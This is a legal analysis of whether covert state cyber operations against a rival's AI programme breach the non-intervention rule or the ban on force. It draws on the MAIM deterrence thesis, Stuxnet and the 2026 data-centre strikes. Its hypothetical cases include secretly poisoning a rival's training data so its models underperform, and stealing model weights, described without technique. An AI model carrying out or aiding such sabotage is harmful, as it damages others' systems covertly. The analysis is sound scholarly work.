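# Covert cyber operations against another state's AI programme and the law of non-intervention

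## The operations, the rule and the order of the questions

The non-intervention rule in international law prohibits states from coercively interfering in another state's internal or external affairs. It binds and protects only states, so it concerns companies and private persons only when a state acts through them, or acts against them to reach another state. Governments and courts developed the rule in disputes about invasions, armed rebels and economic pressure. Governments now agree that it also covers cyber operations, meaning those that one state carries out through computer networks against systems in another, but they have not agreed how it applies.

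One such operation is the secret disruption of another state's programme to develop artificial intelligence. No international court has ruled on a case of this kind. The main difficulty is whether the disruption is done "coercively". Blackmail is coercive, and so is massing an army at a border. Sabotaging a rival's work without making demands or leaving a trace certainly does harm, but it is much less clear that it coerces anyone.

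### Why the question has arisen

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the question pressing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no great power would let a rival acquire it alone. Rivals would sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance, and knowing this in advance would deter every state from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

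The operations escalate in steps. A state begins with espionage, to learn how far the rival has got. It then moves to covert sabotage, which makes the rival's models perform worse than expected for no clear reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors liken this step to Stuxnet, the malicious program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. If covert means prove too weak, the state turns to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Their escalation ladder puts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model) on the same rung as covert sabotage. This makes strategic sense, since both erode a rival's lead, but a lawyer would separate them because copying a model and damaging it are different acts, which the law may well treat differently.

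Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM more as a description than as a plan. Because sabotaging an AI project is easy compared with building one, they think the AI powers already live under this regime and can only choose whether to make it stable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from a policy research institute, likewise treats the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals, by cyberattack or even by strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

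Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later gave fuller reasons for believing the forecast. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, and no rival would trust its promise to use the technology peacefully. The state might also lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Intelligence services and cyber commands need little prompting to act, since spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is their ordinary work. The targets are also vulnerable, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily and security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja think the nearest parallel is American action to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

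Critics have attacked both the forecast and the strategy. Some doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Others fear that a state would strike too early on poor intelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one of four possible futures and rate its risk of war as high. The arrangement, as they describe it, depends on security staying strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere, which nobody can guarantee.

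Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this description mistakes self-defence for aggression, that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that norms will adapt to strategic realities. Coercion, self-defence and aggression have narrower, technical meanings in international law than in an essay on strategy. A threat can be unlawful even if it is prudent or stabilising.

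The idea of stopping a dangerous AI project by force is older than MAIM. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium in 2023 and wanted its signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His proposal rests on a treaty, while MAIM in its simplest form needs none. This difference matters less than it seems, because the country that owns the rogue data centre need not have signed the treaty.

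Different people now hold the fear. The Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown within a single week in September 2026, because they feared that the race might accidentally end in human extinction. It also describes America and China as at odds over any agreement. A government that shares the fear and cannot persuade its rival to stop has an evident motive to stop that rival by other means.

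### Four operations

MAIM covers too many kinds of act for one legal verdict to fit them all, and the law depends on details that strategists have no reason to give. This report therefore uses four hypothetical operations that include those details. In each, State A and State B are at peace. State A's own cyber agency carries out the operation, which settles attribution, the legal link that makes a state answerable for someone's conduct. The target is an AI programme that runs on State B's territory and that State B's government has made part of its national policy.

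1. The copying operation. State A copies the weights of State B's best model and changes nothing. State B still has its model and can go on using and improving it. It has lost only its exclusive possession.
2. The corruption operation. State A secretly corrupts the data on which State B trains a new model, so that the model underperforms. No equipment breaks. State A makes no demand, and State B's engineers put the result down to their own mistakes.
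3. The disabling operation. State A puts a computing cluster out of action without physically damaging it. Through a private channel it tells State B's government that the outages will continue until the programme stops.
4. The destruction operation. State A uses cyber means to wreck data-centre equipment, which State B must then replace. Nobody is hurt, and State A makes no demand.

A small change in any of these facts can change the legal answer. If State A had sent a private message after corrupting the data, State B would have had to choose between giving in and holding out. State B received no message, so it does not know it has a choice to make. The corruption operation is the hardest case for the law, and it is also a likely one, because it is the closest of the operations to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to try once it has finished spying.

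### The non-intervention rule in its two main texts

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids force between states, but the Charter does not expressly set out a general ban on one state intervening in another's affairs. Lawyers rely on a resolution and a judgment for that rule.

The resolution is the *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation*, usually known as the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 24 October 1970. Under the Declaration, no state has the right to intervene, directly or indirectly, in another state's domestic or foreign affairs "for any reason whatever". No state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another state in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages from it. Every state may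 choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems "without interference in any form". A closing sentence preserves the UN Charter's provisions on peace and security, which leaves the Security Council's powers unchanged.

The reference to coercing a state in order to obtain something from it suggests a demand, or at least a victim who gives way, but "interference in any form" does not. The corruption operation fits the second phrase easily and the first only with difficulty. The words "for any reason whatever" also matter, because a state that sabotages an AI programme will usually claim to have a good reason.

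A General Assembly resolution is not a treaty, and voting for one does not by itself bind a state. The 1970 resolution carries unusual weight because of how governments treated it. When the Assembly adopted an earlier declaration on intervention in 1965, the United States called it a statement of political intention, not of law. It made no such reservation in 1970. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, later drew on that contrast when it treated the principle of non-intervention as law binding on both parties before it.

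In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that non-intervention is part of customary law. The United States had supported the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government, and had itself mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. The Court set out a test for prohibited intervention with two elements, both of which must be present. First, the intervention must bear on matters that state sovereignty leaves each state to decide freely, known as the reserved domain or *domaine réservé*. The Court's examples were the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system and the making of foreign policy. Second, the intervening state must use methods of coercion in regard to those choices. Pressure on a state to honour a treaty it has signed may fall outside the rule, however severe the pressure, because the state was not free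 to decide the matter. A public speech criticising a state's economic system also falls outside the rule, because the speaker coerces nobody.

The Court held that coercion "defines, and indeed forms the very essence of, prohibited intervention", but it did not define coercion. It had said it would address only the aspects of the principle relevant to the dispute. Because that dispute involved mines, raids and armed rebels, the Court could simply observe that coercion is "particularly obvious" where a state uses force. No treaty or later judgment has supplied a definition. The leading authority therefore settles the easy cases, where a state uses force, but gives almost no help with operations that involve no physical violence.

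There are two competing accounts of coercion. On the restrictive account, one state coerces another by pressuring its will, normally with a demand backed by a threat or actual harm. The control account adds a second form of coercion, which is taking away a state's ability to control a reserved matter, even if that state never receives a demand or finds out. Moynihan (2019), in *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks*, a Chatham House study, describes coercive behaviour as depriving the target state of its free will over its sovereign functions, so as to compel conduct or an outcome. The mention of free will suggests the restrictive account, but the word "outcome" leaves some room for the control account, since a saboteur can bring about an outcome without influencing the victim's will.

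### How customary law forms

Customary international law forms when states act in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits them to do so. The conduct is called practice, and the belief is called *opinio juris*. Practice without that belief does not create law. For example, heads of state congratulate one another on national days, but none of them thinks it would be illegal not to.

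In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that a rule can be customary law even if states do not follow it perfectly, as long as their conduct is generally consistent with it and they generally treat departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. A state that appears to break a rule but defends itself by citing an exception within it strengthens the rule, because its defence treats the rule as binding. The Court found that non-intervention was customary law even though violations were "not infrequent".

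This reasoning applies to the claim that states would sabotage each other's AI programmes anyway. Even if that forecast is right, frequent sabotage would not make sabotage lawful. The Court accepted that custom can shift when a state relies on a novel right and other states share the claim in principle. In that sense Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms will adapt, but a state would have to claim the right. American officials had openly given reasons for intervening in other countries, including the level of a country's armaments. The Court treated those reasons as statements of policy because the United States had never put them forward as law. A government that corrupts a rival's training data and denies all knowledge of it is even further from claiming a legal right.

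Secrecy also leaves less evidence of what the present rule means. States run cyber operations covertly, and Moynihan observed in 2019 that few had said publicly how they thought the law applied. Even victim states tend to be vague about the law. After the hack of Sony Pictures Entertainment, which the United States attributed to North Korea, Secretary of State John Kerry spoke of a violation of "international norms", and President Obama called it "cyber vandalism" and promised a proportionate response, but neither named the rule that North Korea had broken. More governments have published their views since, and lawyers now rely on those statements for much of their argument about coercion. The statements still concern elections, hospitals and banks far more often than anything resembling an AI laboratory.

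### From breach of sovereignty to armed attack

Intervention is one of several wrongs that a hostile operation may involve, and lawyers usually rank them by gravity.

The least grave is a breach of sovereignty. Every state must respect the territorial sovereignty of others, and a state that sends its police across a border without permission breaks that duty even if it coerces nobody. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can also breach sovereignty without coercion. The claim that it can is called the sovereignty rule. Moynihan found that those who accept the rule had not settled whether any unauthorised intrusion is enough or whether the effects must reach some threshold.

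Intervention is the next level up, followed by the use of force, which Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids. Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its scale and effects, asking how closely it resembles an attack with a conventional weapon. The highest level is the armed attack. The International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, as "the most grave forms of the use of force", from lesser forms, and used the phrase "scale and effects" to separate an armed attack from a mere frontier incident.

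One act can break several of these rules at once. The Court held that an intervention involving force violates both the prohibition of intervention and the prohibition of force. In *Nicaragua*, it found that the United States used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but that merely giving them money was intervention without force.

The ranking governs how the victim may respond. Only an armed attack triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. Against a lesser wrong, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts permitted in order to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. Countermeasures may not involve force, and the 1970 Declaration already forbade forcible reprisals. If State A's agency wrecks a data centre, State B's lawful options depend heavily on how the law classifies the act.

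Most cyber operations fall low in this order. Moynihan describes the vast majority as persistent, low-level intrusions below the threshold of force. *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, takes the same view of cyber sabotage in the race for AI and names prohibited intervention as the primary rule below that threshold. Much therefore depends on coercion, an undefined element of that rule. Without coercion, the legal case against a secret, non-destructive operation may rest on a sovereignty rule whose existence some deny.

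State A may answer that the operation was a countermeasure, if State B wronged it first. It may plead necessity, a narrow excuse for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Or it may invoke self-defence before any attack has occurred. Force used in this way is called anticipatory self-defence if the attack is about to happen, and preventive self-defence if the danger may arise later. In *Nicaragua* the Court expressly gave no opinion on the lawfulness of responding to an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the issue.

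### The order of the questions

Force comes first in any assessment because it changes which excuses are open. The Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so an assessor who finds force cannot fall back on countermeasures. The reserved domain comes before coercion for a simpler reason: if State B had no freedom to decide the matter, no amount of pressure on it would be prohibited intervention. Excuses come last, since a state needs one only for conduct that is otherwise unlawful. An assessor should therefore ask:

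1. Is the operation a use of force, judged by its scale and effects, and if so is it grave enough to be an armed attack?
2. Does it bear on a matter that State B may decide freely, or has State B accepted legal limits on its AI programme?
3. Does State A coerce State B, by pressing it to change its policy or, if the wider account is right, by taking the matter out of its control?
4. If there is no coercion, does the operation break some other duty, such as the sovereignty rule or a treaty between the two states?
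5. If it breaks a duty but is not force, can State A excuse it as a countermeasure or by a plea of necessity?
6. If it is force, does State A have a valid claim of self-defence or an authorisation from the Security Council?

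## Whether the operation is a use of force, and how Stuxnet was classed

A state that uses force against another state normally coerces it too, so an assessor who finds force can usually skip the argument about coercion. The disputed meaning of coercion matters mainly for operations that fall short of force, so the assessor first has to determine where force begins. Lawyers broadly agree that a cyber operation is force if it kills people or destroys equipment on a significant scale, but they disagree about operations that stop equipment from working without damaging it.

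### The scale-and-effects test

No treaty defines force for cyber operations. Most lawyers start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. The Manual is not binding, but governments and scholars often cite it. Under its rule on force, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The Manual takes "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice's test for armed attacks and applies it to the lower threshold that separates force from milder acts.

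This test depends on an operation's results, regardless of the tool used. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, took the same approach in 2012. As the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) records, he said that cyber activities that proximately cause death, injury or significant destruction would likely be viewed as a use of force. His examples were triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam to flood the land below, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control.

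For less obvious cases, the Manual lists eight factors that Michael Schmitt, who helped write it, had developed in his academic work. Severity carries the most weight. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of Schmitt's scheme, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, while minor inconvenience or irritation never is. Immediacy is how soon the effects appear, which matters because slow effects leave time for a peaceful settlement. Directness is the number of steps between the act and the harm. Direct harm can still be slow to appear. *Elements of use of force*, a chapter on the UN Charter's prohibition, explains that a nuclear weapon or a cyber operation may directly cause some of its worst damage late.

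The remaining factors are how far the operation penetrates protected systems, how measurable its effects are, whether it has a military character, how closely a state is involved, and whether international law generally permits acts of that type. The last factor counts against treating espionage, propaganda or economic pressure as force.

The Tallinn Manual presents the factors as a guide to how governments are likely to judge an operation, not as legal criteria, and gives them no fixed weights. This makes sabotage of an AI programme hard to classify, because the factors conflict. A state agency breaks into a closely guarded system, which suggests a use of force. But the effects emerge slowly, are hard to measure and injure nobody. An assessor who gives severity its usual weight will conclude that there was no use of force, although the factors do not strictly require that conclusion.

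### Equipment that stops without breaking

In the CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case for lawyers to practise on, a cyber operation shuts down part of a country's power grid. The control room's reports show normal operation, so staff cannot find the fault, and technicians have to travel to each site and restart the equipment by hand. Many households go without electricity for days. The outage costs money and causes hardship, but it breaks no equipment and injures nobody.

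Some lawyers would call this force if the disruption were significant enough to affect the security of the state. The CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an entry in its online guide to cyber law, reports that France and the Netherlands accept that an operation without physical effects may qualify. The criteria they name include the seriousness and reach of the consequences, the depth of the intrusion, the nature of the target and whether the military was behind the operation. The CCDCOE also notes that Italy has not ruled out treating the interruption of essential services as force.

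Little state practice supports these statements. As of 2022, the CCDCOE found only limited support among states for extending "force" to non-destructive operations against critical infrastructure, and no victim of such an operation had claimed that it was force. A UN working group did not settle the matter either, ending five years of negotiation in 2025 with a report that reaffirmed the existing rules. According to an opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, the group dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force because of objections.

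Another reason for caution, besides the lack of practice, is that the Charter's drafters deliberately left economic pressure outside the prohibition of force. An embargo on spare parts can stop a factory as surely as malware can, so if loss of function were enough to make an act a use of force, lawyers would need another way to distinguish malware from an embargo. The French and Dutch criteria are an attempt to supply one. For now, it is fair to say that a severe, non-destructive attack on an essential service might be force, and that most disruption is not, because a government that declines to rule out a legal position has not yet endorsed it as law.

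### What happened at Natanz

Stuxnet was the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across an international border. It targeted the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in thousands of fast-spinning gas centrifuges. Iran said its enrichment programme was civilian, but other governments suspected it was meant for weapons. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) describes the attack, which came mainly in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010. The malware changed the speed of the centrifuges so that they would shake or distort until they broke, while replaying recordings of normal operation to the plant's operators.

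An earlier version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, interfered with only six of the eighteen cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that an attack on this scale could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators grew suspicious. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, with the damage disguised as poor reliability.

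*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes how Stuxnet misled the Iranians. They would have expected up to a tenth of their centrifuges to fail in ordinary use, but the failure rate may have exceeded a fifth, and the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Officials could not tell whether the cause was bad parts, bad engineering or sabotage, so they shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. One participant in the operation later told the *New York Times* that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". In the corruption operation, State B's engineers also mistake sabotage for faults of their own.

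The figures for Stuxnet's damage are inferences, because nobody outside Iran has inspected the wreckage. The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009. By February 2010 it had disconnected 1,804 of them, which made up 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time.

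Albright and two colleagues were cautious about blaming Stuxnet for the losses. Iran's centrifuges often broke, and a faulty batch might have explained the losses, although it would not easily explain why the machines had run for months before failing. They also could not confirm that the plant used the specific equipment Stuxnet was built to attack. By February 2011 they were more confident. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that they believed the malware had destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges deployed. Three years later, Roscini still thought it unclear whether Stuxnet or defective equipment was responsible.

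Estimates of the delay vary even more. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that a confidential study circulating in US national laboratories put it at one to two years. The Institute's analysts, quoted in the Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. That stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Cato also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who judged that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought that the 2009 version might in hindsight have benefited Tehran on balance.

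This disagreement over delay matters more to a strategist judging whether sabotage works than to a lawyer, because an operation that wrecks a thousand machines can be a use of force even if it fails to stop the programme. For the lawyer, the dispute over what broke the machines is more important, since the case for calling Stuxnet a use of force depends on physical damage.

Stuxnet became public by accident, when a coding error let it spread to computers outside Iran and a security firm in Belarus found it. One of the firm's researchers, Sergey Ulasen, announced the discovery on a security forum on 12 July 2010, according to Lindsay's study of the case. By September the press had linked the malware to Natanz. Its makers had programmed it to erase itself in June 2012, so the public might never have learned of it without the error.

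In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* also attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. He reported that the United States had begun a programme called Olympic Games in 2006, under President Bush and with Israel's cooperation, and that President Obama had expanded it. Neither government has formally accepted responsibility. Vićić and colleagues treat it as established that the two countries created Stuxnet, but Roscini called the evidence "at best circumstantial" and assumed state responsibility only for the sake of his legal analysis.

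Iran played Stuxnet down. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites but that Iran had found it before it could do harm. Within days President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him by admitting to problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, but neither man called the operation a use of force.

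### How lawyers have classed Stuxnet

Most lawyers who have considered the case regard Stuxnet as a use of force, provided that it caused the damage. The first Tallinn Manual (2013) treated it that way because it had damaged equipment, and some of the manual's experts thought the damage was serious enough for an armed attack. Roscini argues that if Stuxnet did break the centrifuges and significantly disrupt the plant, there is little doubt that it was a use of force, but it was arguably not an armed attack. The opinion article in The National classes both Stuxnet and the 2015 cyberattacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine as armed attacks. Its classification of the Ukraine attacks is harder to defend than that of Stuxnet, because its own standard for an armed attack is death, injury or substantial physical destruction, and a power cut does not meet that standard unless people die or equipment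 breaks as a result.

Roscini also examined whether cyber sabotage should be judged more leniently, and concluded that neither the use of cyber means nor the aim of preventing proliferation justifies a special legal regime. The legal scholar Romana Sadurska had observed in 1988 that states tolerate threats of force more readily than force itself, partly because threats usually do less harm. One could make a similar case for malware, which can wreck a nuclear plant without the deaths an air strike would cause, and the muted reaction to Stuxnet seemed to support it. Low casualties may keep such an operation below the level of an armed attack, but it still causes physical damage.

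### What the silence of governments proves

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who wrote the Lieber Institute analysis of AI sabotage, observed in early 2024 that many people argued Stuxnet was a use of force but no state had said so. A defender of covert sabotage could conclude from this that governments may not consider Stuxnet a use of force, or that they may have come to accept such operations as lawful.

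In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, said that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the Commission's commentary, the state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that one can presume it knew. The state must also have had the time and ability to respond, and the practice must affect its interests or rights. Even then, it may have stayed silent for another reason.

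Iran did not know that anyone was attacking Natanz until the summer of 2010, so its silence before then is not evidence of its legal view. After Sanger's report in 2012, it knew a good deal, including which governments stood accused, and its own rights were at stake. Its failure to allege force from then on is the best evidence for the permissive reading. But Iran may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the law. Its officials had told the public that the damage was slight, and a formal complaint of force would have invited questions about how much had broken. A complaint might also have raised expectations of a military response. Iran has not published its reasoning, so these explanations are only plausible, but they are reason enough not to treat its silence as consent.

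The silence of other governments is weaker evidence, because they had press reports of an operation that nobody had acknowledged, against a plant that was not theirs. Every state arguably has an interest in upholding the prohibition of force, but that does not oblige each of them to give a legal opinion on an operation reported in the press.

The saboteurs' own conduct is also weak evidence of customary law. In the Commission's view, confidential conduct cannot help to form custom until other states know about it. Stuxnet did come to light, but the states said to be responsible never claimed a legal right to carry it out. Hiding an operation does not show that a government thought it unlawful either, since fear of retaliation explains secrecy just as well.

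Governments' open statements of law are better evidence than their silence. Koh gave his account of force in the same year as Sanger's report, and destroying a thousand centrifuges easily fits his phrase "significant destruction". He made no exception for sabotage that a government keeps secret or directs at a weapons programme. Still, the silence weakens the case for calling Stuxnet a use of force in one respect, because a lawyer making that case is applying general principles and cannot cite any government that has applied them to the facts.

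### Other cases of sabotage

Lawyers and strategists cite several other operations, but none settles whether a covert cyber operation of this kind is a use of force. Corn and Jensen mention the German bombing of a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, when the United States was still neutral. It shows that peacetime sabotage is old, but it happened almost thirty years before the UN Charter prohibited force.

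The alleged Soviet pipeline explosion of 1982 would be the earliest cyber case. Thomas Reed, a former US official, wrote that the CIA tampered with software the Soviet Union planned to steal, and that the software then caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline. Corn and Jensen repeat the story as fact, but Lindsay notes that the scholar Thomas Rid found little to corroborate it, though an explosion of that size should have had plenty of eyewitnesses. The evidence is too weak for an assessment to rely on this case.

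Reports of American interference with North Korean missile tests raise a different problem, because missiles under development often fail anyway and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a test was sabotaged. Vićić and colleagues discuss these "left-of-launch" operations, which aim to disable a missile before it takes off, while Corn and Jensen say only that the United States was "possibly" interfering.

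The power failure at Natanz in April 2021 is better documented, since the blackout itself is not in doubt. Corn and Jensen attribute it to Israel. In *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, the journalist Kim Zetter reported that David Albright suspected the sudden loss of main and backup power had destroyed some centrifuges, which operators must slow down gradually. If he was right, the saboteurs broke the machines by cutting their power, and the operation belongs with Stuxnet. If the centrifuges survived, it looks more like the power-grid scenario. The public evidence did not establish that the saboteurs used cyber means.

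### The 2026 strikes on data centres

Data centres have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026 drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and cited the facilities' support for American military and intelligence networks. Fire, structural damage and water from the fire-suppression systems put the facilities out of service, and banks and payment companies in the region reported outages. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Mint also reports that in October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres that belonged to the Russian technology company Yandex and housed supercomputers with advanced American chips. Ukraine was retaliating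 for Russian attacks on its own facilities, and it later hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

These strikes took place during armed conflicts, in which a separate body of law governs what the parties may attack, so they are of little help in deciding what a state may do to a rival in peacetime. The Charter still applies in wartime, and whether Iran could lawfully strike Emirati or Bahraini territory is a serious question under Article 2(4). But an explosive drone strike is clearly a use of force, and the Tallinn factors are not needed to classify it. The strikes do show how physically vulnerable large computing sites are, and Mint points out that damage to power or cooling equipment can disable a data centre whose servers are intact. An assessor must therefore check the whole site before concluding that an operation caused no physical damage.

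### Classifying the four operations

The copying operation is not a use of force. Roscini holds that operations that only extract information can never be force, because they do not damage property, harm people or disrupt infrastructure. Strategic value is not part of the test, even if the stolen weights are worth billions and their loss ends State B's lead.

The corruption operation is very probably not force either. Corn and Jensen reach this view about data poisoning, the usual name for this kind of sabotage. The comparison with Stuxnet complicates this conclusion because both operations secretly spoil a national programme and lead its engineers to blame themselves, but Stuxnet is believed to have broken machines. The answer could change if State B put the corrupted model in charge of something dangerous and people died. An assessor would then have to decide whether the deaths followed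 directly enough from State A's act, given that State B itself chose to deploy the model.

Whether the disabling operation is a use of force depends on what the cluster does. If it only trains models, the outage delays a research programme, and even the French and Dutch positions would have to be extended to cover it. If hospitals or the power grid also depend on the cluster, the case for force is much stronger, especially if the outage injures people. Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, but State A's threat of more outages in its message to State B falls under that prohibition only if the outages themselves are force. On the stated facts alone, the operation probably falls below the threshold.

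The destruction operation is a use of force if the damage is significant. A few ruined servers might not be enough, but a hall full of specialised equipment that State B must replace would be, by the reasoning most lawyers apply to Stuxnet. The operation is probably not an armed attack, because nobody is hurt and the damage stays within one facility, but the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was one, so the opposite view is possible. The distinction between a use of force and an armed attack would not be decisive for the United States, which has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger a right of self-defence.

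## Whether a state may decide freely about its AI programme

Three of the four operations probably fall short of force, so the next question is whether they bear on a matter that State B may decide freely. State A can argue that they do not, because no state is free to endanger all the others. The law on cross-border harm gives this argument some support, but not enough to establish it.

### How wide the reserved domain is

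Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, places a matter in a state's reserved domain if international law leaves the state any discretion over it, even where some rules apply. Limiting the domain to subjects that international law does not touch, as the term suggests, would leave it almost empty today, because treaties and custom bear on nearly everything a government does. Genocide is outside the domain because no state may choose to commit it. Asylum policy, an example from Moynihan's Chatham House study, is inside it because human rights law restricts what a government may do with asylum seekers but still leaves it a choice among lawful policies.

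Milanovic cites a 1923 advisory opinion on Britain's objection to French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, called the scope of a state's exclusive jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. Nationality was in principle a matter for each state, but obligations it had undertaken towards other states could restrict its discretion. An assessor therefore has to check which obligations State B itself has accepted, and these may change over time.

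Lawyers disagree more about the term *domaine réservé* than about the scope of what is protected. Moynihan would rather drop the term because it refers to domestic jurisdiction and so leaves out foreign policy, but she too concludes that the protected area is broad. Denmark keeps the term and, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, treats the examples in *Nicaragua* as a non-exhaustive list.

A single dispute may fall partly inside the domain and partly outside it. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies blockaded Qatar and made thirteen demands. Qatar was free to decide whether to host a Turkish military base and whether to keep the broadcaster Al Jazeera on the air, but arguably not whether to support terrorist organisations, as its neighbours accused it of doing. Milanovic therefore sorts the demands one by one. The same method suits AI, because a demand that a state end its programme is very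 different from a demand that it let somebody check that the programme is safe.

### AI development by analogy

No international court has decided whether AI development belongs to the reserved domain, so the case for including it rests on analogy. Two of Milanovic's examples come close. The first Trump administration pressed governments around the world to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G telephone networks. Milanovic has no doubt that this interfered with their internal affairs, because no international obligation told them which supplier to choose. His other example is the American ban on exporting newer microchips to China, which had the express purpose of hampering China's ability to develop and make such chips. Here he is more careful and says only that developing chip production is "arguably" within the reserved domain. (Whether export controls of this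 kind are also coercive is a separate matter.)

A government that decides to build its own AI models is choosing which technology the country will depend on, as it does when it picks a telephone network. It is also trying to acquire an industrial capability, as China is with chips. A state that may decide freely whose 5G equipment to buy should arguably also be free to decide whether to train a language model.

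A state has the same freedom when its AI programme is military. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting the level of a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. State B is as free to pursue advanced AI for its army as it is to buy tanks, unless it has agreed to some limit.

State A is likely to object that it has good reason to fear State B's AI. The Huawei example helps answer this objection. The United States said that it feared Chinese espionage through Huawei's equipment, and it may well have been right to, but Milanovic does not treat that fear as a reason to take the choice away from the buyers. Similarly, State A's fear gives it a motive to interfere, but whether State B is free to continue depends on State B's own obligations. The analogy is limited because a badly chosen telephone network mainly endangers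 the country that installs it, whereas the complaint about advanced AI is that it could harm everyone else. That complaint must rest on a legal duty, and the duty to prevent cross-border harm is the obvious candidate.

### When the target is a private laboratory

In the four operations, State B's government has made the programme part of its national policy. In many countries, though, private companies do most of the advanced work, and the non-intervention rule covers an operation against a company only if it also affects the state. Moynihan takes this to mean that the operation must affect the victim state's exercise of its sovereign functions.

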